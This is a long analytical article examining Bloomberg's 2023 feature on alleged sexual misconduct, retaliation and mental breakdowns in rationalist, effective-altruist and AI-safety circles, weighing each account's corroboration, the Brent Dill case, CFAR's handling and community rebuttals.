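# Bloomberg's 2023 investigation of abuse and psychological harm in rationalist and AI-safety circles

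## What did Bloomberg publish, and whom was it about?

*Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, by Ellen Huet, is a magazine feature about alleged sexual misconduct, mental breakdowns and drug use in a small, well-funded part of the San Francisco Bay Area's technology world. Bloomberg Businessweek published it online on 7 March 2023 and in print in the 13 March issue. The people it covers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and many of them have arranged their careers, friendships and homes around preventing that. Huet covers startups and Silicon Valley culture for Bloomberg, and previously reported on crime for the San Francisco Chronicle.

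The article appeared under several titles. The print headline included "AI apocalypse", another version included "killer rogue AI", and a third was "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession". The web address refers instead to problems in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, that go beyond Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange had collapsed four months earlier. Someone shared the article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, under the title *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*. The confusion is understandable, because the article covers two subjects. Huet wrote about a belief and the people who fund it, and about how some women say men treated them, and she argued that the two stories belong together.

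Based on interviews with eight women, Huet wrote that sexual harassment and abuse in this subculture are "distressingly common". Opportunists used the prospect of doom to excuse their behaviour. When human extinction seemed to be at stake, a complaint about one man could seem less important than his research. Women who reported abuse say they suffered socially and professionally for it. Some AI researchers also believed that the stress of expecting an apocalypse was contributing to psychotic breaks, episodes in which a person loses touch with reality. Huet wrote that the movement "valorizes extremes", which gives its members clarity but can also provide cover for despicable behaviour. Much of this is a report of what people said had happened to them. Huet's own conclusions, that abuse was common and that belief in a coming catastrophe contributed to it, are harder to establish than any single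 account.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalists are a community that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. They aim, as Huet put it, "to keep their thinking unbiased, even when the conclusions are scary". The scariest is Yudkowsky's own, that hostile AI could kill everyone within decades. But according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, he and two others founded it in 2000, under a different name, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem.

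Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, partly to build up the field. LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, grew out of these posts in 2009. The team that runs LessWrong says the site has a strong interest in AI partly because many members want to improve the world as much as possible and became convinced years ago that AI would be a very big deal.

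A quarter of LessWrong's users said in a 2013 survey that they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It is about a boy wizard who tests spells by experiment. Yudkowsky used many chapters to point readers to LessWrong, and some to ask for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.

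Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill strongly influenced it, and its name dates from 2011. Many effective altruists give to global health charities or work on animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who think the far future matters so much that preventing human extinction should be a top priority, and AI is one of the risks that worry them most. The movement's central body is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It runs the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences and supports local groups, according to the Forum's page *Centre for Effective Altruism*. CEA also has a community health team, which receives complaints about misconduct. The team aims to "prevent and address interpersonal and community problems", according to *CEA will continue to take a principles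 first approach to EA*.

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Rationalists and effective altruists in the Bay Area outlined the field together, and the three circles never fully separated. Later in 2023, researchers who had examined what the field's funders paid for described "a tightly networked series of communities" in Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* In their example, a person reads a book on superintelligence, looks for others who take the idea seriously, and finds them on the EA Forum.

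Huet acknowledged that many people belong to one group and refuse the label of another, and noted that those who have drifted from an orthodoxy call themselves "post-rationalist" or "EA-adjacent". These distinctions matter in a story about abuse because they bear on who could have done anything about it. CEA ran its own conferences and had staff to take complaints, while a party of rationalists in a private house had no such staff. One commenter under *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* thought that most of the toxicity came from the rationalist side, where there were "virtually no mechanisms of feedback".

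### How work, home and friendship ran together

CFAR did much to turn an online readership into a local community. It began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI, and reports that it ran about 60 immersive workshops, each four and a half days long, before stopping in early 2020. It resumed them in 2025. In a fundraising post, *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025), its head, Anna Salamon, estimated that programmes of that length or longer had roughly 1,900 guests in those years. A workshop is a retreat with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. Many guests told Salamon that they had not managed to make friends since college until they attended one, and she says CFAR designed the workshops to have that effect. Some guests then moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI.

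Salamon openly acknowledges that the workshops had other purposes. A large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. When she considered which guests deserved attention and a second invitation, she looked mostly for people who might do good AI safety work, give money, organise alumni or spread the culture. She now thinks she and other leaders passed these narrow preferences on to the people around them.

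This is one leader's recollection, written years later to explain how the new CFAR would differ from the old, and it is not an account of abuse. But it is an insider's support for part of Huet's picture, that how much a person counted in this scene depended a lot on how useful they seemed for the problem of AI.

Sonia Joseph, whose story opens and frames the feature, moved to the Bay Area to work in AI and found that a scene that had looked sprawling online was very close-knit in person. Many rationalists and effective altruists lived together in group houses, worked together, invested in one another's companies and socialised mainly with each other. Some were polyamorous, with several partners at once and everyone's knowledge. Newcomers went to parties at the group houses or joined Facebook chat groups with hundreds of members. Huet stressed that the founders, executives, investors and researchers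 of the local AI industry moved in the same circles.

A young woman at one of these parties could therefore be talking to a man who might hire her, fund her project, share a house with her friends, ask her out, or do more than one of these. Unlike a sizable employer, a group house has nobody whose job is to hear complaints. Some complaints went to the police, and others went to a community mediator, often an untrained volunteer, who handled them privately among people who all knew each other. This arrangement doesn't make abuse inevitable, and many people evidently found the first real friends of their adult lives in it. But a woman who accused someone risked losing both her job prospects and her social life, and several of the women told Huet that this happened to them.

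### Money and timing

According to Huet, the scene mattered beyond its members because it had become rich. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a blog post about his new zeal for preventing an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By Huet's figures, it gave $2 million to longtermist causes in 2015, and six years later its yearly giving to them had passed $100 million. MIRI alone received $7.7 million from it in 2019. Bankman-Fried, a longtime effective altruist who had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then brought together leading EAs to run a Future Fund that was to spend $100 million a year.

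Funding came from few sources. The EA Forum's pages on CEA and MIRI (the latter titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*) list Open Philanthropy as the largest donor to each as of mid-2022. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, told Huet that social influence was concentrated too. When high-status people said AI risk was vital, others deferred, and she was never clear how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer.

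Effective altruism had critics before FTX collapsed in November 2022. The month before, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) was scornful of funds that spent millions on "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". After the collapse, MacAskill said in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* that if Bankman-Fried and other executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had not acted on the principles of effective altruism. By the end of the year, Bankman-Fried faced criminal charges. The charges intensified existing criticism and suspicion of the movement, according to Carmichael's (2023) series *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*.

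In February 2023, a month before Bloomberg, TIME published its own investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism. That winter, ChatGPT's success also set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk from AI, according to MIRI. A year earlier, most Businessweek readers would probably have seen a feature on this subculture as a curiosity, but by March 2023 they had heard of effective altruism because of an alleged fraud and of fears about AI extinction risk because of ChatGPT.

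The editors used the first of these. The print subheading begins with effective altruism becoming "a punchline after Sam Bankman Fried's implosion" and ends with "alleged abuse". FTX has little to do with the abuse the women describe, but its collapse made the story timely, and some of the money had come from it.

### The build of the article and its sources

Huet begins with Joseph at 14, an ambitious girl who felt out of place at her suburban Massachusetts high school and read HPMOR four times in her teens. The fan fiction led her to Yudkowsky's other writing, then to effective altruism and the Bay Area. There she heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, which her peers dismissed as minor compared with the threat from AI. She later made her own allegation against an AI researcher she had dated, then moved to Canada, where she kept working in AI.

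Alongside this story, Huet tells the history of the movement and its money, then turns to psychological distress. Her main case is Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, describes dropping out of a doctoral programme and giving up on retirement planning once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity in 20 years. He told Huet that people in that frame of mind lose the ability to care about anything else. Huet's next sentence applies "that inability to care" to the alleged mistreatment of women, and the part on abuse begins. Much of her argument depends on this link, but Yuan had been talking about his own studies, savings and old friends.

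The article describes abuse ranging from casual misogyny, at what Huet calls the low end, to sexual assault. It closes with the paper clip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Huet compares the community's devotion to saving the world with that AI's fixation.

The eight women came from "all levels of the community", and five of them say that men in it committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some, including Joseph, spoke under their own names, and others spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Huet also talked to current and former members of the community, several of whom told her that its dynamics could be "cult-like". The rest of her evidence was already public. Taylor had described her breakdown in a LessWrong post, and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher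 at Google Brain, had written on the EA Forum about the sexual attention she received at EA meetups, in a post she later removed. Joseph had filed a report with the San Francisco police.

Huet named only one of the accused men, Brent Dill, who had volunteered and worked for CFAR. CFAR itself had issued statements about his case. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment. Joseph, like many of the women, asked Huet not to name the man in her account, to protect herself from retaliation. Omitting names is ordinary practice in this kind of reporting, but it means outside readers cannot tell whether two of the women are describing the same man, or find out how any of the unnamed men would respond.

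## What did the women allege, and what supports each account?

Huet's range, from casual misogyny to sexual assault, combines four kinds of allegation: sexist remarks, unwanted advances, sexual assault or misconduct, and retaliation against women who complained. The evidence that might exist differs between them. Only people who were present can confirm a remark, while retaliation such as cancelling a speaking invitation usually leaves an email.

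Six women have individual accounts in the article, apart from the two who accused Brent Dill. Five of the six gave their names.

| Woman | What she alleges | Date in the article | Accused man | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacqueline Bryk | A demeaning remark | None | Unnamed "prominent rationalist" | None |
| Sonia Joseph | An introduction as "ratbait" | None | Unnamed | None |
| Sonia Joseph | A founder defended sex with children, then insisted on staying the night | Her age, 22 | Unnamed | None in Bloomberg; a roommate spoke to TIME |
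| Sonia Joseph | Sexual misconduct by a researcher she dated | None | Unnamed | Her police report |
| Keerthana Gopalakrishnan | Sexual pressure from partnered men at meetups | None | Several, unnamed | Her own signed post of November 2022 |
| Rochelle Shen | A mediator's appeals to protect an accused man's career | None | Unnamed | None |
| Anonymous woman | Sexual abuse, then lost work and invitations | None | Unnamed "prominent AI researcher" | None |
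| Angela Pang | Assault | None | Unnamed | By her account, he at first admitted wrongdoing |

The article contains no reply from any of these men, apart from the later denial that Pang mentions. Every account is therefore one-sided, which is hard to avoid when a reporter has promised not to name the men.

Joseph, Pang and the anonymous woman seem to be three of the five interviewees who alleged sexual assault or misconduct. The other two may be Dill's accusers, or women whose stories Huet left out.

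### Two remarks and a dinner

Bryk, a writer on the edges of the rationalist community, said a prominent rationalist had condescendingly told her she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Joseph said that in her early days in the Bay Area, a rationalist man introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait", "rat" being short for rationalist. Huet mentioned no witness to either remark, although the second man in Joseph's story would have been one.

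Two remarks are weak evidence about a community of thousands. However, one woman in effective altruism wrote on the EA Forum that the way of talking Huet described, including both remarks, felt very familiar. She said nobody had sexually harassed her, but casual sexism had demoralised her. Another woman wrote there that she had seen nothing to suggest effective altruism was worse than other communities, and that she was tired of seeing positive reports from women count for less than salacious ones.

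When Joseph was 22, people encouraged her to have dinner with a startup founder of about 40 who moved in rationalist circles, because he had a close connection to the investor Peter Thiel. The man boasted that Yudkowsky had modelled one of the main professors in HPMOR on him. According to Joseph, he also told her that it was normal for grown men to have sex with 12-year-old girls, and that this was a noble way to pass down knowledge. She says he then followed her home, insisted on staying over and slept on her living room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

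Joseph describes a well-connected man, nearly twice her age, who told her that he saw nothing wrong with sex between adults and children and then imposed himself on her for a night, though she doesn't allege that he touched her. Her account has some outside support. TIME had dated the dinner to 2018 and found a roommate who confirmed that Joseph had talked about it. But TIME's version left out the night on the floor, so the roommate may not have been confirming that part.

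Several EA Forum readers thought they recognised the founder and said organisers had since barred him from various events. One believed he had also made the remark to Bryk. If so, two of these stories concern the same man, which readers could not have known from the article alone.

Huet used the dinner to illustrate a broader claim that many rationalists thought their reasoning led them to better conclusions than other people's and made ordinary moral codes obsolete. Joseph's story shows one man making an argument of this sort, but not how many others would have accepted it.

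### Gopalakrishnan's post

Huet wrote that polyamory and relationships with much older men were common in the scene. She considered neither harmful in itself, but several women told her that influential older men used these norms to get more partners.

Her example was Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher in her late twenties. At EA meetups, men who already had partners propositioned her and lectured her that monogamy was outdated and non-monogamy more evolved. In November 2022, within days of FTX's collapse, she had written on the EA Forum that any reasonably attractive woman who joined an EA community would get many sexual requests to join polycules, networks of people connected through polyamorous relationships. Some of the men who asked had high status or controlled funding, so refusing them was risky, and many did not accept a first refusal. She wanted a stricter code of conduct, in line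 with Title IX, the American law against sex discrimination in education. She also wanted people to take sexual assault cases to the police and stop relying on community mediation.

The post made general claims about a culture. After a reader questioned how common such behaviour was, Gopalakrishnan added that she had experienced it more than three times in less than a year of EA events, and that two friends who had been involved for longer reported more. TIME later reported that a particularly troubling incident of sexual harassment had prompted the post, but she declined to describe it publicly.

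Her account is stronger than most of the others in one way, because she wrote it under her own name months before Bloomberg published anything, in a place where people who knew the scene could answer her. But she described no specific incident and named no man, which weakens it. She said she left names out to avoid getting into more trouble.

One commenter on the post, who had organised events and whom some women felt safe reporting to, had heard a few similar stories. A mathematician who had spent years running support groups for women in her departments agreed that mixing professional and private life was especially bad for women. But she thought many of the post's claims were wrong or misleading, and that the worst behaviour it described was much less common than it suggested. After Gopalakrishnan edited the post to make clear that she was reporting her own experience, the mathematician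 conceded that much of this criticism no longer applied.

Other readers objected to how the post tied polyamory to predatory behaviour, or to a line implying that a female executive in Bankman-Fried's business had gained from a relationship with him. One reader called the post bigoted. Gopalakrishnan replied that this comment had made her feel very unsafe and was why she was taking the post down. The commenter answered that "bigoted" referred to the post, not to her.

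Huet covered all this in one sentence, writing that the post was "strongly downvoted" and that Gopalakrishnan eventually removed it. When the article appeared, a reader on the EA Forum called the sentence "misleading at best". The argument had begun several months earlier. In November, Haupt (2022) asked in *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?* why the post was no longer available, and reported the next day that some people saw the removal as evidence of censorship. But Gopalakrishnan had asked for the removal herself, within about a week of the post going up.

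One of the people who replied to Haupt found an archived copy of the post, which had a score of +64 from more than 200 votes. Gopalakrishnan had put the text on her website with a note calling it heavily downvoted, which is probably the source of Huet's wording. Another commenter thought the note was misleading because the post could just as fairly be called heavily upvoted. A third said the most anyone could claim was that the post was "controversial."

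If each vote had counted for one point, a score of 64 from 200 votes would mean that 132 people voted for the post and 68 against. EA Forum votes carry different weights, so the real split may have been quite different, but the score could not have stayed that low without a good deal of downvoting. Many readers did vote against the post, but "strongly downvoted" still gives the wrong impression, because most people would take it to mean that the community had rejected the post, and its score was positive.

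Gopalakrishnan also saw more than her post's score. A commenter who had criticised the post admitted feeling bad that the criticism had received more points than the post itself. That may have looked a lot like rejection to Gopalakrishnan.

She explained herself further in signed replies to Haupt in January and February 2023. She wrote that she had hoped to prompt action from within the community but decided after a day or two that none would come. The responses felt "mob-like" to her. Some treated the problem as normal for any community, some dismissed it, and others attacked her. With a full-time job and her name on the post, she felt increasingly unsafe. She said she would not have wanted to delete individual comments, including the one about bigotry, because she believed in free speech. Her main complaint was that effective altruists liked talking but didn't act.

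Ivy Mazzola, who helps to organise EA communities, disputed most of this. Mazzola replied that CEA staff had offered to talk to Gopalakrishnan, that kind comments had been rising to the top, and that the post had been gaining votes by the day, so "heavily downvoted" was not an honest description. Mazzola also reported starting a project because of the post and hearing from CEA's community health team that they were working on a similar one. But Mazzola admitted that organisers had told nobody about these plans, and that this made it easy to conclude that they were doing nothing.

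### Three allegations of assault or misconduct

Joseph's most serious allegation is of sexual misconduct by the AI researcher she had dated, which she also reported to the San Francisco police. Huet didn't specify the alleged misconduct, and the term can cover anything from harassment to rape. Huet also didn't say when it allegedly happened or what the police did about it.

Joseph's police report proves only that she made a complaint, but it gives her account some support. She made her accusation to the authorities, in a dated document, before she made it in a magazine, and knowingly filing a false police report is a crime in California. Huet mentioned no document in the other two cases of alleged assault.

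In May 2024, a year after the feature and after she had left for Canada, Joseph spoke publicly about the AI scene again in a post on X. Salon's *"Coercive climate" of Silicon Valley's AI boom fuels "troubling" sex parties* (2024) reported it as part of a call by female AI researchers for more openness about what they allege is a culture of sexual coercion in Silicon Valley. This charge is about a social world and is broader than the ones she had made to Huet, so it does little to help anyone judge what she said about the founder or the researcher.

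The second woman, who asked Huet not to identify her because she feared reprisals, says a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her. Huet doesn't name him or say what he did or when, and nearly all of the account concerns what happened after the woman confronted him. It is the weakest of the three accounts as evidence of assault, because readers have to rely entirely on Huet's judgement that the woman was credible.

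Pang, who was 28, found rationalists through their posts on Quora and remembers her joy at discovering people who thought as she did. She had been trying a vegan diet to reduce animal suffering, and effective altruism's talk of optimisation appealed to her. She says someone in the community assaulted her, at first acknowledged that he had done wrong, and later denied it. The denial felt to her like a second violation. She told Huet that everyone believed her, but that this "wasn't enough". Pang, who grew up in a violent household, compared the experience to an incident of domestic violence in a grocery store, when onlookers stared at her family and went on shopping.

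An admission made in writing or in front of other people would be the best corroboration in any of these accounts, but Huet didn't say whether he made one. Everyone believed Pang, which suggests that people around her at least knew of the accusation and found it convincing.

Pang corrected the impression many readers would have taken from this passage, that nobody in authority had helped her. One reader wrote on the EA Forum that they hoped CEA's community health team was working out what had gone wrong in cases like hers. Pang replied that Julia Wise of CEA had handled her case "extremely respectfully" and had wanted to ban the man. Pang had hoped for more options than a ban, and felt there was not enough structural support to reach a solution that would have satisfied her, but she thought CEA had done a decent job overall. She complained "much, much more" about the culture and certain parts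 of the rationalist community, where she said a lack of moderation left abusers feeling empowered. She also said that she and the man were working on a joint statement.

Pang's comment changes the account of how people dealt with the assault, but she withdrew nothing about the assault itself. In this case, a staff member whose job was to receive complaints took one seriously and proposed a penalty, which is quite unlike the treatment other women in the article describe. The comment also shows the limits of a conference ban. An organisation can keep a man out of its conferences, but it can't make him stand by an admission, and it has little say over who comes to a rationalist house party.

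### What the women say happened when they complained

Women who had gone to the police or to community mediators told Huet that people labelled them troublemakers and ostracised them while protecting the men. This seems to have harmed some of the women as much as the original incident did.

Joseph's allegations split the community, and she says people questioned her mental health to discredit her. Several people in the community had suffered real breakdowns, which may have made doubts about her easier to believe. Such doubts are also hard to answer, because distress is a normal reaction to sexual assault but a sceptic can always treat it as a symptom of mental illness.

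Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house on the fringes of the rationalist community, told Huet that the woman who mediated an allegation of sexual misconduct kept reminding her how much the man stood to lose. Shen recalled the mediator saying "You don't want to ruin his career" and urging her to consider the community as well. Huet did not make clear whether the allegation was Shen's own or whether Shen was involved as the head of a house. The account is Shen's recollection of a private conversation, without the mediator's side.

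Even so, the story is believable, given how mediation worked. A volunteer who handles a complaint among acquaintances usually knows the man, and will keep meeting him and his friends whatever she decides. She has no power to investigate and no organisation to support her, so it is easiest for her to urge restraint. A professional might also ask a complainant to consider the consequences for the man, but would be expected to ask about the consequences for the complainant too.

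The anonymous woman says that after she confronted the researcher, employers rescinded job offers, conferences cancelled her talks and organisers disinvited her from AI events. She says others in the community told her that allegations of misconduct hindered progress in AI safety, and one person suggested that an "agentic" option would be to kill herself. Rationalists use "agentic" to praise people who take bold initiative.

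The lost work should be the easiest claim in the article to check, because job offers, programmes and invitations exist in writing, and so do the messages that withdraw them. Huet doesn't mention seeing any of these records. She also doesn't report an explanation from an employer or a conference, perhaps because asking for one could have revealed who the woman was. The reason for the cancellations is harder to establish. The woman connects them with her confrontation because they came after it, and several withdrawals in a row would be quite a coincidence if they were unrelated. But employers rarely give the real reason for dropping a candidate, so she may not be able to prove the connection even if she is right.

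The remarks about AI safety are important to Huet's thesis because they show people weighing an accusation against the fate of the world. The peers who dismissed Joseph's questions about male leaders made a milder version of the same comparison. Shen's mediator is a weaker example because, as Shen quotes her, she appealed to the man's career and the good of the community, and a woman could hear the same appeals in a church or university department with no connection to AI.

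On the EA Forum, several readers attacked the reasoning behind these remarks. One countered that anyone in AI safety who commits sexual assault is harming the advancement of AI safety, and thought that whoever had suggested suicide to the woman should leave the community as soon as possible. Another rejected the idea that a talented researcher's output could make up for predatory behaviour, arguing that someone who abuses colleagues and damages the field's reputation has given strong evidence that they were never serious about doing good.

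These readers were responding to a report of what unnamed people had said in private, and nobody on the Forum defended the remarks. That is mildly reassuring about the community's stated values, but it is weaker evidence of how its members behave when the accused man is a friend or a boss.

### What anonymity protects and what it hides

The women withheld names because, in a scene this small, a few details would be enough to identify an accuser. Naming the man would also identify her to everyone who knew them as a couple or as colleagues. A commenter who was in touch with some of Huet's sources said those sources felt safe speaking because they had left these circles and built other networks. That fits Joseph, who was already in Canada.

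Anonymous accounts like these differ from rumours because Huet interviewed the women, knew who they were and could question them. A magazine may also check much more than it prints. But readers can't repeat the checks or find out whether other women have complained about the same man. Friends of his who remember things differently can't come forward, because they don't know the story is about him.

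Anonymity also makes it hard to learn from the cases how the community responds to complaints. One EA Forum commenter argued that a woman could more safely let Bloomberg print identifying details if her community had already turned against the man, while a woman who had faced retaliation had good reason to refuse. The identifiable cases would then make the community look better than it was. Another commenter objected that some anonymous accusers might have received support, or might never have told anyone in the community, so their anonymity doesn't prove retaliation.

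The objection is sound, and the first argument also has a weakness. Joseph gave her own name even though, by her account, people had tried to discredit her. But she withheld the man's name, which readers would need to find out what the community did about him. One reader of both investigations, who was considering leaving the community over them, got stuck on this point in both Joseph's and Pang's cases. The reader wanted to know whom Joseph had told, whether she had given them the researcher's name, and whether anyone who knew of the allegations was still employing or funding either man.

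## Had the accused men already been excluded?

Few of the readers who responded to Huet disputed the women's accounts. Their most common complaint was that she had described old events as if they were current and had not told her readers that the community had since expelled the men. If they are right, the article is mostly a history of failures that people have repaired, but if not, some of these men were still meeting young women who knew nothing about them.

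### The case that the story was out of date

CatGoddess, an EA Forum commenter who lived in a group house, objected that the article gave no dates for most of its incidents, although many happened years ago, so readers would take them as current. Huet also drew conclusions about the present that CatGoddess thought untrue, such as that AI safety is a toxic field to work in. CatGoddess's own house had barred Dill, and a friend had told CatGoddess that the startup founder from Joseph's dinner could no longer attend meetups for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog that many rationalists follow. The article nevertheless gave the impression that the men had kept their standing. CatGoddess made a similar point about breakdowns at MIRI, and found it hard not to think that Huet had misled people deliberately.

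CatGoddess also wrote that assault and harassment were bad however long ago they happened, and that it was probably good for people to know about them. Someone replied that it would have helped if the article had given each man's position in the community both at the time and now.

The reader who was thinking of leaving the community, and who wanted to know whom Joseph had told, then replied to the article almost paragraph by paragraph. The reader said that at least two of the accused men, Dill and the founder, had been shunned and formally banned. Some of the others might well appear in a published list of past complaints, several of which had ended in bans from EA events. For any man who was neither banned nor listed, the reader argued, the article didn't say whether he worked for an EA organisation or led anything, so no one could judge what should have been done. The mediator in Shen's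 story seemed to be a volunteer helping acquaintances, so her conduct revealed little about anyone outside her own circle. The reader admitted to knowing the Bay Area scene only from reading about it.

Mazzola, the EA organiser who had disputed Gopalakrishnan's account, added that the reports were years old, that they concerned rationalists far more than effective altruists, and that people had dealt with some of the cases over five years earlier. Another commenter said that LessWrong's users already knew all of it and had discussed the cases at length when they first came out.

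This is a serious objection, but it bundles together several claims that can come apart. An incident can be old without anybody having done anything about it, and a man can be under a ban that Huet openly reported. What people outside the community can find out about each man looks like this:

| Accused man | When | Known exclusion | In the article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent Dill | Allegations in 2018 | CFAR's ban; at least one group house | CFAR's ban, yes |
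| Founder at Joseph's dinner | 2018, according to TIME | Slate Star Codex meetups; EA events, by commenters' accounts | No |
| Researcher Joseph dated | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| "Prominent AI researcher" | Unknown | Unknown; his accuser says she lost invitations | No |
| Man Pang accuses | Unknown | CEA wanted a ban, by Pang's account | No |
| Man in the case Shen described | Unknown | Unknown | No |
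| Men at EA meetups | About 2022 | Unknown | No |

Mazzola's claim that everything happened years ago is wrong about the last row. Gopalakrishnan wrote her post in November 2022 about less than a year of EA events, so the behaviour she complained of was at most about 16 months old when Bloomberg published. Pang's case was also still open in one sense, since she and the man were working on a joint statement when she commented. CatGoddess claimed only that many of the incidents were old, which is more defensible. But four of the seven rows have no date, and a critic who faults Huet for leaving out dates can't then assume that those incidents happened early.

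### Brent Dill

Huet told Dill's story in a single paragraph. In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them during their relationships with him. Both were 19, and he was about twice their age. Both said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme BDSM scenarios far beyond what they were comfortable with. A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against him, and the summary largely cleared him. The committee wrote that people should see him as an ally, and that he "embodies a rare kind of agency and a sense of heroic responsibility". Huet added, in brackets, that after an outcry CFAR apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events.

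The rebuttal fails in the one case where Huet named the man, because she gave the year, the apology and the ban. CatGoddess could still complain about proportion, because the committee's praise takes up more room than the ban and Huet didn't mention that people well beyond CFAR had turned on Dill too. One person recalled in the long reply that the rest of the community had rallied to Dill's accusers and driven him out, and thought this was exactly how a healthy community should react.

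CFAR has in some ways criticised itself more harshly than Huet did. According to its fullest statement, published about six months after the scandal broke, Dill moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014, took part in two CFAR workshops and worked or volunteered at three other programmes, including a 2017 summer camp for high school students. Many staff already found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethics, and CFAR now calls it an obvious error to have ignored this when choosing people for a youth programme. At the camp he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go, and the student does not feel harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but did not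 ban him from anything else.

In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, the committee in Huet's paragraph. CFAR had appointed it the year before to hear disputes and recommend action. It had three unpaid members, one of whom was on CFAR's staff. In April the council advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders agreed without knowing what the allegations were, because the council had left them out of its report for privacy. The leaders later accepted that they should still have noticed something was wrong. The report repeated Dill's favourite stories about himself almost word for word and, as CFAR put it, "largely read like a pro-Brent press release". The council had no policy on when to approach an accused man's other former partners, which is the obvious way to find out whether a complaint is part of a pattern. After the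 complaint, Dill came to at least two more parties after CFAR workshops.

Three Medium posts ended this in September 2018. The council responded by emailing some people in the community, naming the person who had complained in confidence and saying that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR said that this claim was false and had confused the community's first reactions. Two days after the email, CFAR dissolved the council, apologised and banned Dill, at first only until a better process could review the case. By the following spring, CFAR considered the allegations credible and believed that Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners.

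Huet left out this conclusion, which would have shown CFAR taking the accusers' side, and the story of the summer camp, which would have made CFAR look worse. Her omissions therefore don't all point in the direction CatGoddess suspected. CFAR was also slow to tell the story itself. A LessWrong commenter who had pressed its leaders to be more candid noted that CFAR must have known in September much of what it disclosed in the spring, including Dill's work for CFAR, his friendships with staff and the events at the camp.

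On the EA Forum, one commenter was bitter that CFAR had "stood by him until there was public outcry". Another agreed that this was damning for the leadership, but thought it reflected well on everybody else, who had yelled at a respected organisation until it changed course. The first replied that many of the people with bad judgement had kept their positions.

The community did eventually exclude Dill, and more thoroughly than most communities manage. But CFAR's procedure for such complaints had cleared him, and CFAR itself thought this could have made it easier for people to trust him if nobody had gone public. Detailed public accusations, made eight months after the first private one, got him excluded. A complainant who used only the official procedure would have had an experience much closer to the ones in Huet's article than to the one the rebuttal describes.

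*Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, a later post by a former coordinator of meetups for Slate Star Codex readers, offers one explanation for the council's strange report. According to the post, people in a community dispute, unlike the two sides in a criminal case, rarely disagree about what happened. They argue over the character of the accused, the character of the accuser, and how much the accusation matters given the other two. The post uses the first Dill report as an example, and the passages that Huet quoted fit well, since they are all about how valuable Dill was. If a ruling is a judgement on a whole person, an accuser has good reason to keep quiet about all but the most serious misconduct, because she may not want to ruin the accused and can expect his friends to examine her character as well.

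Even Dill was not excluded everywhere. In May 2026 the pseudonymous organiser of a neighbouring online community defended him. Defender (2026), in *Brent Dill*, wrote that Dill "didn't do anything wrong", that everyone close to the matter accepts his version, and that the two of them were now working together. The post doesn't set out that version and offers little beyond testimonials from people who know Dill, so it is a poor reason to doubt what CFAR concluded after months of looking into its own conduct.

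### The startup founder

The rebuttal is much stronger in the founder's case. Commenters who thought they recognised him said he had been unwelcome at EA events for many years. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, confirmed on LessWrong that he had banned the man these commenters had in mind from the blog's meetups, for a combination of reasons. Huet mentioned none of this. She used the dinner to show how members of the community reasoned their way past ordinary morality, and readers weighing that claim would have wanted to know that some of the community's organisers had excluded him.

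She may have had a decent reason for leaving this out, since she was keeping his name out of the article and each further detail would have made him easier to identify. But mentioning that organisers had since barred him from some events would have revealed very little, and much less than the detail about the HPMOR professor, which is how readers recognised him.

Nobody in the discussion gave a date for the ban from EA events. If it came before 2018, it did not stop people in the scene from encouraging a 22-year-old newcomer to have dinner with the banned man because he knew Peter Thiel, and a ban from conferences could not have prevented a private dinner.

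The founder also spoke at an online meetup for Slate Star Codex readers despite being banned from the blog's meetups. An EA Forum commenter dated the event to 2020, and its organiser dated it to 2021. The organiser, who lives in Israel and had known the founder for about ten years, took full responsibility. He said that Alexander had neither approved the event nor endorsed the invitation. He called the talk incoherent and in places offensive, and said he would not invite the founder again. He seems not to have known about any ban, and nobody who saw the announcement told him.

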